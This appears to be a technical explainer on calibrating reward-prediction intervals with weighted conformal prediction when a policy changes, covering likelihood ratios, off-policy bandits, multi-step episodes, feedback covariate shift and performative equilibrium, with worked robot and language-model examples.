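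Average coverage can also be well above the target. Without ties, the ordinary method's coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), but Tibshirani and colleagues found no comparable limit for the weighted method. A single case with a large weight can raise the running total of the shares from far below 90% to far above it.

### Finding the likelihood ratio

When the engineer knows both policies and the predictor scores complete episodes, the ratio requires no estimation. Everything except the action probabilities is the same under both policies and cancels, which leaves

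w(x) = [π(a₁ | s₁)/π_b(a₁ | s₁)] · [π(a₂ | s₂)/π_b(a₂ | s₂)] · …,

where π is the target policy and π_b the behaviour policy. A language model computes the probability of each token, or word fragment, as it writes, so a developer with access to both models can calculate the ratio for any response. A constant error in all the weights does no harm, because it cancels when they are divided by their sum.

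If the behaviour policy is unknown, for example because people operated the robot, the likelihood ratio has to be estimated from data. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If p(x) is its estimated probability that x is new, the odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)) are proportional to the likelihood ratio. The classifier needs no reward labels, so it can train on thousands of episodes that no expert has watched. In the aerofoil experiment, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. Logistic regression had an advantage because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes. The random forests sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

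A camera image contains far more than five features. When the robot in the earlier example moves to a different room, a good classifier separates old and new episodes perfectly. With the same limits, every old episode gets a weight of 1/99 and every new one a weight of 99. Nearly all of the total weight then lies at infinity, so the interval is infinite, even if the ordinary interval would still have had 90% coverage in the new room.

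The engineer can avoid this problem by basing the weights on a summary of the episode, such as whether it contains a near-fall. This replaces a ratio that is nearly impossible to estimate with the assumption that, for each value of the summary, the nonconformity scores have the same distribution under both policies. Checking this assumption requires new labels. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for data in which the whole shift enters through a few variables.

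The same choice arises when a language model faces prompts on new subjects. If only the mix of subjects changes, each prompt's weight is the new share of its subject divided by the old share. If the new subjects never appeared in the calibration set, this ratio is infinite. A developer can instead give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new one. This may well bring coverage closer to the target, but the exact guarantee no longer applies, because it requires weights based on likelihood ratios rather than similarity.

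### Large weights and infinite intervals

The interval is infinite whenever the new case's own share exceeds α, because the calibration scores then never accumulate a share of 1 − α. If S is the sum of the calibration weights, this happens when

w(x)/(S + w(x)) > α, or equivalently w(x) > S · α/(1 − α).

Likelihood ratios average 1 under the behaviour policy, so S is about n unless the weights vary widely. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the interval is then infinite when the new case is more than about 11 times as probable under the target policy as under the behaviour policy. With the engineer's 50 cases, the limit is about 5.6. If all weights are 1, a finite interval requires at least nine calibration cases, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

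Uneven weights also make q less stable, even when it is finite. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one case dominates. In the aerofoil experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weighting than without it. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the calibration set cut down to the effective sample size. Coverage varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample size explained the extra variation.

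These limits already matter in the earlier example, where training raises the share of exploitative responses from 5% to 50%. An exploitative response therefore has weight 10 and an ordinary one about 0.53. A calibration set with 47 ordinary and three exploitative responses has an effective sample size of just under 10. A new exploitative response has 15% of the total weight, so its interval is infinite. A new ordinary response gets a finite interval, but each exploitative calibration case has 18% of the total weight, so q is at least as large as the worst of their three errors.

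Average coverage is back above 90%, but the intervals have little practical value. Half of the new responses get infinite intervals, and the rest get a margin sized for exploitative responses. A calibration set of 50 would need at least seven exploitative responses to give a new exploitative response a finite interval, and only about 1% of such sets contain that many. An infinite interval is at least a visible warning, which the ordinary method would not have given.

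The likelihood ratio for best-of-N selection is exactly N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the share of the original policy's responses to the prompt that have a lower predicted reward than the selected response. This ratio is at most N. A developer can estimate u without labels by generating many responses from the original policy and scoring them with the reward predictor.

In the earlier example with 16 equally good candidates, the ordinary lower reward bound failed for 81% of the selected responses. With a very large calibration set, weighting restores 90% coverage by raising the margin from the 90% to the 99.3% quantile of the original errors. For normally distributed errors, the margin grows from 1.28 to 2.48 standard deviations. With only 50 labels, the effective sample size is about 6. If the calibration weights sum to 50, about two thirds of the selected responses get a lower bound of minus infinity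 because their own weights exceed 5.6.

### Predicting the reward before the action is known

So far the predictor has rated episodes or responses that already exist. A user may instead want to predict the reward a policy will earn in a given situation, before it chooses an action. The simplest version of this problem is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a context x, takes one action a and receives one reward y. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) constructs an interval for y from the context alone.

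A change of policy has a different effect here. The contexts keep the same distribution, because they arise before the agent acts. The action isn't part of the input, so the distribution of the reward in a given context is an average over actions,

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) · π(a | x),

with an integral in place of the sum if actions are continuous. Replacing π_b with π changes this average even though P(y | x, a) stays fixed. The shift has moved from the inputs to the relation between input and label, so a weight on x alone cannot correct it. Taufiq and colleagues therefore weight each pair of context and reward by

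w(x, y) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) π(a | x) / Σₐ P(y | x, a) π_b(a | x).

Suppose a robot can carry a cup slowly or quickly, and in a certain context the expert rates 5% of slow trips and 30% of quick ones below 5. The robot goes slowly 80% of the time under the behaviour policy and 20% under the target policy. The probability of a low rating therefore rises from 10% to 25%, so low ratings have weight 2.5 and the others about 0.83. These weights are less extreme than the ratios of the action probabilities, which are 4 for the quick trip and 0.25 for the slow one. Averaging over actions removes differences between the policies that don't affect the reward.

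The new case's weight depends on its unknown reward, so a context does not have a single q. The method instead goes through a grid of possible rewards. For each value y, it computes w(x, y), finds the weighted quantile, and keeps y if its nonconformity score is no larger than that quantile.

The weights require two estimated models, one of the behaviour policy and one of the reward distribution P(y | x, a). The method draws a number of actions from each policy, 500 in the main experiment, and averages the estimated density of y over each set of draws. The ratio of the two averages is the estimated weight ŵ(x, y). If the estimated weights are scaled to average 1 under the behaviour policy, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

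Δ = ½ · E|ŵ(x, y) − w(x, y)|,

and the expectation is over the behaviour policy's data. This is the total variation bound again, with Δ as the distance between the true target distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. If the engineer in the cup example used a weight of 2 instead of 2.5 for low ratings and 0.89 instead of 0.83 for the others, and every context were like this one, Δ would be 0.05 and the guarantee would drop from 90% to 85%.

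In the main simulation, Taufiq and colleagues used four actions and 5,000 calibration cases. A parameter that controls the action probabilities was 0.3 for the behaviour policy and 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 for the target policy. Target coverage was 90%. The table gives coverage and interval length, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 90%, length 9.00 | 87%, length 9.00 | 85%, length 9.00 |
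| Weighted, estimated weights | 90%, length 9.08 | 90%, length 9.48 | 91%, length 9.97 |
| Weighted, true weights | 90%, length 8.91 | 90%, length 9.25 | 90%, length 9.59 |
| Quantiles of the estimated reward model | 90%, length 8.78 | 88%, length 8.94 | 87%, length 8.33 |
| Reweighted quantiles that ignore the context | 89%, length 24.14 | 91%, length 32.96 | 94%, length 43.12 |

At the larger shift, weighting restored coverage but made the intervals about 11% longer than the ordinary ones. Errors in the estimated weights accounted for about 4 of those 11 percentage points. The method in the fourth row uses the same model of the reward but takes the interval directly from it, which gave 87% coverage, compared with 91% when the model was used only to compute weights.

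The second experiment used 30,000 pairs of users and websites from a Microsoft data set, with relevance scores from 0 to 4. Each action recommended one of five websites. The behaviour policy chose the site with the highest predicted relevance half the time, and the target policies chose it progressively less often, down to 10% of the time. The ordinary method's intervals became wider than necessary, as its coverage rose from 91% without a shift to 96% at the largest shift. The weighted method's coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. Weighting can therefore also narrow intervals that are too wide because a new policy's outcomes are easier to predict.

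The model of P(y | x, a) is the weak point for learned rewards. It is itself a reward predictor, and it is harder to get right because it must estimate the whole distribution of the expert's ratings for each action. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) deliberately gave a method of this type a wrong density model, and its intervals no longer reached their 90% coverage target. An engineer who can wait until the episode is complete doesn't need this model, because the episode's weight then depends only on the action probabilities.

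Zhang and colleagues avoid the density model by selecting calibration cases instead of weighting rewards. For each case, they draw a second action with probabilities proportional to π(a | x)/π_b(a | x) and keep the case if the two actions match. In the cup example with an evenly split target policy, the second action is slow 20% of the time and quick 80% of the time. The kept cases are then half slow and half quick, matching the target policy, but only 32% of the data remain. Drawing the second action from the target policy itself would generally select the wrong mixture. In this example, 80% of the kept trips would still be slow, because slow trips are four times as common in the data.

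The selection can change the mix of contexts, because some contexts produce matches more often than others. Ordinary weights on x, which depend only on the two policies, correct this. If the behaviour policy is known, coverage is at least 90% for any sample size, however poor the reward model is. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on a short-video platform, in which the action was whether to show users a pop-up recommending the search function and the outcome was how often they searched. The basic method and three refinements covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes.

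### Episodes with many steps

A small difference between two policies becomes a large likelihood ratio when it recurs at every step. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.05 per token over a language model's 200-token response, so that the new policy typically makes each token about 5% more probable than the old one did. The logarithms add up to 10, so the response has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With 99 calibration cases, the largest weight that allowed a finite interval was 11. Even if the calibration weights averaged exactly 1, a finite interval for this response would require about 198,000 labelled cases.

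In practice the calibration weights would usually average much less than 1. Suppose the logarithms of the per-token ratios are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0.05 under the new policy. The median weight of an old response is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The expected weight is still 1, but only because extremely rare responses have enormous weights, and a calibration set of 99 will usually contain none of them. The effective sample size is then often no more than one or two.

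The selection method of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem in another form. It keeps a calibration episode only if the second action matches at every step. If each step keeps 32% of the data, as in the cup example, five steps keep about 0.3%, or roughly seven episodes out of 2,000. Zhang and colleagues reduced the waste by weighting all episodes by their chance of selection, and by repeating the random selection up to 100 times and combining the intervals. Coverage was generally close to 90% in simulations with three, four and five steps, but they describe the method as inefficient for long episodes and leave the problem open.

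*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the weight w(x, y) to whole episodes, where x is the starting state and y the total reward. The paper shows that this weight equals the average product of the action ratios over all behaviour-policy episodes that start in x and earn exactly y. This averaging again makes the weights less extreme, but the average is hard to estimate. Simulated episodes almost never earn exactly y, and a neural network trained on the products tends to output zero everywhere, because most of the products are near zero and a few are enormous.

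Their test was a warehouse problem in which an agent decides each day how many items to order. Each day, a policy either followed a near-optimal rule or ordered at random. The behaviour policy ordered at random with probability 0.4, and the target policies did so with probabilities from 0.15 to 0.65. For the target policy at 0.65, each random order can multiply the ratio by up to 1.625, so the ratio can reach about 16,000 over 20 days and 270 million over 40.

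Foffano and colleagues could estimate each weight as a simple average over training episodes because the states and rewards took few values. Over 20 days, intervals with a symmetric margin kept their 90% coverage for all the target policies, but they became much wider as the target policy moved further from the behaviour policy. These intervals stayed centred on the behaviour policy's typical reward, so the margin had to be wide enough to reach the target policy's rewards. Calibrating the lower and upper ends separately let the whole interval move, which gave shorter intervals with better coverage. Over 40 days, a comparison method without a conformal guarantee quickly lost coverage unless the two policies were nearly the same.

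Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, limit the number of ratios instead. They consider tasks with no fixed end, where later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Each calibration label is a pseudo-return, the sum of the rewards observed over k steps and a random draw from a learned model of the remaining return. The method therefore multiplies only k action ratios, however long the task lasts. The weights set the probability of drawing each calibration segment, and the method combines the intervals from repeated draws.

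A larger k makes the weights harder to estimate but reduces the effect of errors in the learned model. The bound on lost coverage has a term for each source of error, and the model term is proportional to the square root of γᵏ. With γ = 0.8, raising k from 1 to 5 cuts that term by 36%. In two simulations over this range of k, coverage stayed near 90% and the intervals became longer as k grew. Intervals taken directly from the learned model had too little coverage.

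The policy shifts in these simulations were mild. In the first, the agent moved between two states, and the probability of switching changed from 0.4 to 0.5 in one state and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the other. The largest possible ratio is 7.6 over five steps and about 190,000 over the full 30 steps of each recorded episode.

The approach also calibrates the intervals against pseudo-returns, which come partly from a model, so an error in that model can affect both the prediction and the label used to check it. It needs a reward for each step, which an expert who gives each episode a single rating does not supply. The coverage bound holds only as the calibration data grows without limit. The resampling places no probability mass at infinity for the new case, so the intervals stay finite even when the weights are too uneven to trust.

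### Coverage from one weighted calibration set

The weighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, is an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage with a particular set can differ more from that average under weighting, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) extends Vovk's stronger guarantee to the target policy's rewards, so that coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled data.

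The method uses rejection sampling. Let B be the largest ratio of target to behaviour probability for any action in any context. The method keeps each labelled case with probability π(a | x)/(B · π_b(a | x)) and discards the rest. The kept cases are independent draws from the target policy's distribution, so the exact binomial rule that Vovk developed for ordinary calibration sets applies to them without weights. Like the selection method of Zhang and colleagues, rejection sampling needs no model of the reward density. It also works for continuous actions.

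On average, only one calibration case in B survives. For α = δ = 0.1, the binomial rule needs at least 22 surviving cases to give a finite interval. If B is 10, as it would be for the exploitative responses, about 220 labelled calibration cases are needed. For long responses, B can be extremely large unless the training method caps the ratios. When the behaviour policy is unknown and the weights are estimated, the permitted miss rate rises by up to the average error in the weights, or by up to half that if the estimated weights are scaled to average 1.

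Wan and colleagues compared rejection sampling with the method of Taufiq and colleagues in 1,000 simulations with continuous actions, 2,000 labelled cases and a coverage target of 80%. The true rewards followed a mixture of two normal distributions, but the density model assumed a single one. The method of Taufiq and colleagues generally fell short of the target, while rejection sampling reached it in most runs. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 99% lengthened the intervals only moderately. The target policy took the same average action as the behaviour policy and varied less around it, so the ratios stayed small and rejection sampling kept much of the data.

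## What if the policy learned from the calibration data or keeps being updated?

Ordinary weighting is valid only if the calibration labels played no part in training the target policy. When labels are scarce, the robot's engineer might be tempted to break this rule by calibrating the intervals, then refitting the predictor on all 80 labelled episodes and training the next policy on its predictions.

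As an extreme example, suppose all 50 calibration episodes have the same predicted reward, the expert always gives the same episode the same rating, and the next policy repeats the episode the expert rated highest. The engineer sets an upper bound on the reward by adding the 46th smallest underestimate, y − f(x), to the prediction. The repeated episode has the largest underestimate, so its label always lies above the bound. If the policy instead repeated one of the 50 episodes at random, the bound would hold 92% of the time.

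The simplest remedy is to keep the calibration set out of policy training as well. The predictor learns from the 30 training episodes, the policy learns only from the predictor, and the other 50 labels influence neither. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that the calibration cases are then independent of the new ones given the training episodes, so ordinary weighting applies. The drawback is that 50 of the 80 labels never improve the policy.

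### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang and colleagues also developed a method that uses every label for both training and calibration. It handles what they call feedback covariate shift, in which the new inputs depend on the earlier labelled data but the relation between input and label stays fixed. The labelled cases must be independent draws from one distribution, but any training procedure that ignores their order will work.

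The likelihood ratio now depends on the data D that trained the policy:

v(x; D) = P(x under the policy trained on D) / P(x under the behaviour policy).

As in ordinary weighting, suppose we know all n + 1 cases, n labelled and one new, but not which one is new. If case i is new, the policy learned from the other n cases, so the chance that case i is new is proportional to v(xᵢ; all the other cases). Ordinary weighting uses the same policy in the numerator of every case's weight, but here each case needs its own policy, trained on the other n cases.

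The new label is unknown, so the method tries each candidate value y in turn:

1. Add the new episode x with the label y to the labelled data.
2. Leave out one of the original cases, retrain the predictor and the policy on the rest, and compute the score and the weight of the case left out. Repeat this for every original case.
3. Compute the score and weight of the new episode from models trained on the n original cases.
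4. Divide the weights by their sum. Keep y if the new episode's score is at most the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores.

The set of remaining values has coverage of at least 1 − α for any sample size and any predictor. The behaviour policy must still be able to produce every episode that the retrained policies can.

With 80 labelled episodes and 11 possible ratings, the engineer would have to train 881 predictors and policies to get the interval for one new episode. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, two simple kinds of predictor, n + 1 fits are enough because each left-out prediction is a linear function of y. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

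### Coverage and widths for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design, where an algorithm proposes amino-acid sequences that a model predicts to be good. They used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of these differences at a red and a blue wavelength, so every sequence the algorithm could propose had a label.

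In each trial, a ridge regression was trained on 96, 192 or 384 random sequences. The algorithm then drew a new sequence with probability proportional to exp(λ·f(x)), where f(x) is the regression's prediction. At λ = 0, the new sequence comes from the same distribution as the training data, and larger values of λ make sequences with high predictions more likely. Each setting had 2,000 trials and a coverage target of 90%.

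For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the target and reached at most 92.4%. The intervals were wider at higher λ and narrower with more training data. With 96 training sequences at λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the data set.

The interval width matters for choosing λ. In the red data, the average predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2, fewer of the designed proteins had an interval entirely above the brightness of one of the parents.

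Ordinary weights have no coverage guarantee here, but in these experiments they often gave intervals that were too wide rather than too narrow. These intervals differed most from the leave-one-out intervals when data were scarce, λ was high or the regression was flexible, because a single label then has more influence on which sequences the algorithm proposes. Ordinary weights may therefore be an adequate approximation that needs less computation when no single label changes the policy much.

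A second experiment used data splitting, with 10,000 calibration sequences for a protein that packages the contents of a virus. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 the design distribution had moved so far that more than 17% were infinite, and therefore uninformative, even with 10,000 labels.

### Many rounds of training and labelling

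A policy may also be updated over several rounds, each time learning from labelled episodes that earlier versions produced. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the weights to this situation. The process starts with n independent labelled cases. In each round, a policy trained on all the data so far produces one new case, which is then labelled and added to the data.

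The extension again asks which of the known cases is the newest, but it now considers the whole order in which they could have arrived:

P(case i is newest) = (total probability of all orders that end with i) / (total probability of all orders).

This formula holds for any joint distribution that has a density. If the cases are exchangeable, every order is equally likely and each case has weight 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. In that sense, exchangeability only makes the weights easy to compute. Without any simplification, computing the weights for 51 cases would require the probability of each of the 51! orders.

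Under feedback covariate shift, the sum is simpler because the probability of each label given its input is the same in every order and cancels. The order of the initial n cases also doesn't matter. After two rounds, the sum therefore runs only over the ways to choose which case came second-to-last and which came last. For each choice, the method multiplies the probability that a policy trained on the other n cases would produce the second-to-last case by the probability that a policy trained on those n cases plus the second-to-last would produce the last.

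With 50 initial cases, there are 2,652 such pairs after two rounds and about 417 million sequences of five after five rounds. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the last d rounds. With d = 2, the fifth round requires 2,970 terms. This makes the weights approximate, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

They tested the approximation on the same fluorescent proteins, starting from 32 sequences with λ = 8. With ridge regression and d = 2, coverage stayed above the target in all five rounds. Coverage with the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below the target in rounds two to four, so ignoring earlier rounds can make intervals too narrow.

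A second test used a neural network, with 32 initial sequences for training and 32 for calibration. Coverage stayed at or above the target for all ten rounds with d = 3 and d = 4, with almost the same results for both, but some intervals were infinite. In a third test, the algorithm repeatedly requested labels for the cases where its model's predictions were most uncertain. The method kept its coverage for 70 rounds, and the intervals narrowed as labels accumulated.

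The neural-network test used data splitting to avoid retraining for each term. This version only evaluates the models already fitted in each round, so it is more realistic for a policy that takes days to train. It still relies on likelihood ratios for whole cases. For long episodes, these are as extreme as in ordinary weighting, and this method multiplies several of them together.

### When only the size of the shift is known

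When the likelihood ratios are unavailable or too unstable to use, the engineer can sometimes still bound the total variation distance d between the two policies. Coverage falls by at most d, so the simplest correction is to calibrate at the level 1 − α + d. If d is 0.05, a 95% interval from the old data has at least 90% coverage under the new policy.

Developers of language models usually track a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio over cases from the target policy, and its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on total variation:

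d ≤ √(KL/2).

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats gives d ≤ 0.071, so a 90% target requires calibration at about 97%. At 0.02 nats the bound is 0.1, and the required level is 100%, which makes the interval infinite.

Working with the KL divergence directly is less wasteful. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi, 2024) takes this kind of approach. According to *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the method makes coverage robust to every distribution within a chosen f-divergence ρ of the training distribution. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and KL divergence is one example.

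For KL divergence, the required level follows from a short calculation. Suppose an interval contains a share b of the labels under the behaviour policy and a share z under the target policy. Sorting the cases into hits and misses cannot increase the divergence, so

z·ln(z/b) + (1 − z)·ln((1 − z)/(1 − b)) ≤ ρ.

To guarantee 90% coverage, we set z = 0.9 and solve for the b above 0.9 that makes the two sides equal. The table compares this level with the one from Pinsker's inequality. The last column gives the number of calibration cases needed for a finite interval at the KL-ball level.

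| KL divergence | Level from Pinsker's inequality | Level from the KL ball | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 97.1% | 93.7% | 15 |
| 0.02 nats | 100% | 94.9% | 19 |
| 0.1 nats | infinite interval | 98.3% | 60 |
| 0.19 nats (best of 2) | infinite interval | 99.4% | 168 |
| 0.5 nats | infinite interval | 99.97% | about 3,800 |
| 1.84 nats (best of 16) | infinite interval | above 99.99999% | about 2.4 billion |

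The entries for best-of-N selection use its exact divergence, ln N − (N − 1)/N, and show how much is lost by knowing only the size of a shift. With exact likelihood ratios, choosing the best of 16 equally good candidates required the 99.3% quantile, which needs about 150 calibration cases. The correction for the whole ball must also allow for a shift of the same size that moves probability only towards episodes whose labels the interval misses.

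Full training can move the policy much further than best-of-16 selection does. In the earlier 200-token example, the log-ratio averaged 0.05 per token, which adds up to 10 nats. That is 500 times the divergence at which the Pinsker correction becomes infinite, and the KL ball would require roughly 10⁴⁵ calibration cases. To keep the whole response within 0.01 nats, the average log-ratio could not exceed 0.00005 per token.

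### Adding a margin for each policy update

The episodes can change completely while the scores barely change, as in the earlier example of the robot in a different room. An alternative is therefore to bound how much a policy update can change the scores.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a car driving near a pedestrian. A predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path, and the nonconformity score is the largest distance between the forecast and the actual path. These scores determine a safety margin, called the radius, that the car's planned route keeps around the forecast. But the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new route changes the scores.

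The method repeats a cycle:

1. Drive the current plan many times and take a high quantile q of the scores.
2. Compute the most that a change of plan could move the pedestrian. This is a constant B times the largest change in any of the car's control inputs.
3. Choose a new radius at least as large as q plus this movement, and plan a new route with it.
4. Drive the new plan and recalibrate.

The third step is circular because the movement depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. A numerical search can find a radius that satisfies the condition. There is also a formula if the plan changes by at most a fixed amount for each metre of radius. Multiplying that amount by B gives a number κ (kappa), the most that the scores can move for each metre of change in the radius. If q is no larger than the current radius r, the new radius is

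(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In an experiment with drones, the radius r started at 8 metres, the first measured quantile q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. If q is larger than r, the radius grows to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

The guarantee assumes a safe starting radius and that the car's and the pedestrian's movements respond smoothly to changes in position and control, with known limits on how strongly they respond. Each new radius then covers at least 1 − α of the scores with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 150 runs after every update. The chance of at least one bad calibration set can grow with each update, so the theorem does not ensure that all the radii from 20 updates were valid.

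The radius approaches a stable value if κ is below 1/3 and the calibration sets keep growing. If the error in each estimated quantile is at most C, the final radius is within C/(1 − 3κ) of that value.

In a simulation of the car and pedestrian with 1,000 runs per update, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Recalibrating without the extra margin gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, but it recovered once the radius settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero.

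In the drone experiment, the radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre and coverage stayed above 90%, even though κ was too large for the convergence theorem to apply. All the methods avoided collisions, including those without a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

### When caution causes the shift

A margin meant to make a policy safer can invalidate the calibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. A controller must keep a position x at or above zero. In its model, the velocity equals the control input u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so pushing away from the boundary moves the system towards it. The model's error grows in proportion to the input.

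The calibration policy always applies a gentle input of −0.3, which happens to be safe. Over two seconds, the 90% quantile of the largest model error is about 1.34. A controller that uses this figure as its safety margin pushes harder to stay clear of the boundary. This raises the model error above 2.5 in every run, so coverage drops from 90% to zero, and the controller always leaves the safe region.

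The remedy is the same cycle of calibration and added margins. The theorem requires a bound on how much any policy change can raise the score from the same starting state, and the bound in the 2026 paper grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if each step can enlarge a deviation by 5%, the deviation can grow about 11-fold over 50 steps and 17,000-fold over 200.

In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, calibrating once covered 66.8% of the scores, and recalibrating without a margin covered 87.2%. The full method covered 99.8%, far more than the 90% target. There were no collisions with any of the methods, so the extra coverage made no difference to safety in this test.

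### What a sensitivity margin would require of a reward predictor

For a learned reward, the score is the gap between the expert's label and the prediction. A policy update can change both, so the margin has to grow by the largest possible change in the prediction plus the largest possible change in the label. Suppose an update moves the robot's path by at most one centimetre, which changes the predicted reward by at most 0.8 points and the expert's rating by at most 0.5. The engineer would have to add 1.3 points to the old margin of 1.8.

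The engineer can study the predictor's sensitivity without labels, but needs labels to study the expert's. Ratings also often jump. If a cup stands at the edge of a shelf, moving it one more centimetre may make it fall and turn an 8 into a 1. A bound that holds for every episode must then allow for a seven-point change in the label, even if such falls are rare.

Language models pose a further problem because an update that changes one early token can lead to a completely different response. The score may then change by nearly the full width of the rating scale, so a margin that always holds would be too large to be useful. One could instead bound how often the response changes, but that again means using total variation distance.

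### Calibration at a fixed point

If repeated training, deployment and recalibration converge, the engineer can aim for coverage at the fixed point, where retraining the predictor on the data its own deployment produces leaves it unchanged. Research on performative prediction covers this kind of feedback between predictions and data. It includes cases where the relation between input and label changes, such as when a chatbot's answers gradually alter what its users rate highly.

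Li and colleagues control the error rate on the way to a stable setting. Their method starts with a threshold so cautious that it causes no loss and relaxes it gradually. A new threshold t is acceptable if

measured loss at t + allowance for sampling error + τ·(old threshold − t) ≤ α.

The last term guards against the shift in losses that the new threshold causes. τ (tau) must be at least as large as the true sensitivity, which limits how much the distribution of losses can shift per unit of change in the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence keeps the expected loss at or below α, and the last threshold's expected loss is within a chosen distance of α.

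Li and colleagues tested this on credit data with simulated applicants who adjusted their applications to win automatic approval. They limited the average loss from wrong approvals to 0.3 and used 2,000 applicants in each round. The measured sensitivity was at most 1.38. The average loss stayed within the limit when τ was at least 1.38, and also for some smaller values.

For reward intervals, the threshold would be the margin q and the loss would be the miss rate, smoothed slightly because the theorem assumes a continuous loss. The engineer could start at q = 10, which covers the whole rating scale, and reduce it step by step. Fifty labels per round would be too few with Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to allow for sampling error. At 90% confidence, the allowance alone is 17 percentage points, so the engineer could never take the first step with a 10% limit on the miss rate. The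 sharper bounds that Li and colleagues use in practice reduce this allowance.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* studies when coverage at the fixed point is possible. It describes the strength of the feedback by a number L, such that two predictors a distance e apart produce data distributions that differ by at most L·e in total variation.

When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every such environment. The proof compares two environments, using a predictor that outputs the probability of a good outcome. The true probability is always slightly higher than the prediction in the first environment and slightly lower in the second, so the two look almost identical under any given predictor. But repeated retraining pushes the prediction towards 1 in the first and towards 0 in the second. A method that cannot tell them apart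 must either risk predicting the wrong outcome or include both outcomes in its set.

When L is below 1, coverage is achievable but needs more data. A small error in the predictor shifts the data, which shifts the next predictor, and this feedback can enlarge the error by a factor of up to 1/(1 − L). The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 needs 4 times as many samples as L = 0, and L = 0.9 needs 100 times as many.

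In simulations, bringing the excess miss rate below 2 percentage points took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 samples, which is about 200 without feedback (L = 0) and 1,290 at L = 0.7. In a separate test on credit data with simulated manipulation, coverage fell well below the 90% target when intervals were calibrated on the original data. Retraining and recalibrating on the new data kept coverage near 90%, but the intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong.

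The process can stop near the fixed point. If the final predictor is within distance e of it and the engineer calibrates on fresh data from that predictor's deployment, coverage at the fixed point is at least 1 − α − L·e.

For a policy trained on predicted rewards, L depends on how strongly the policy favours high predictions. Suppose it produces each episode with probability proportional to exp(λ·f(x)) times the episode's probability under the behaviour policy. This policy maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. If we measure the distance between two predictors by the largest difference between their predictions, L is at most λ/2. With λ = 1 per rating point and a predictor within 0.1 points of the fixed point, coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points.

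The threshold L = 1 has no direct meaning for rewards measured in points. Rescaling the ratings from 0–10 to 0–100 divides L by ten without changing the policy. The coverage bound also stays the same, because the distance e grows tenfold.

A policy that always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward has no finite L. If two actions have predicted rewards of 6.40 and 6.41, a change of 0.02 in one prediction can reverse the choice and change every episode. Retraining may then never converge, however many labels the expert provides.

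## What can fresh expert labels do during training?

The corrections described so far estimate errors under a new policy from old labels and assumptions about the shift. An expert who rates episodes from the current policy can replace those assumptions with data.

### Checking coverage on the current policy

The simplest check is an audit, in which the engineer pauses training, has the expert rate 50 random episodes from the current policy, and counts how many ratings fall inside their prediction intervals. If true coverage is 90%, the audit's estimate of coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 · 0.1/50), or about 4 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 labels.

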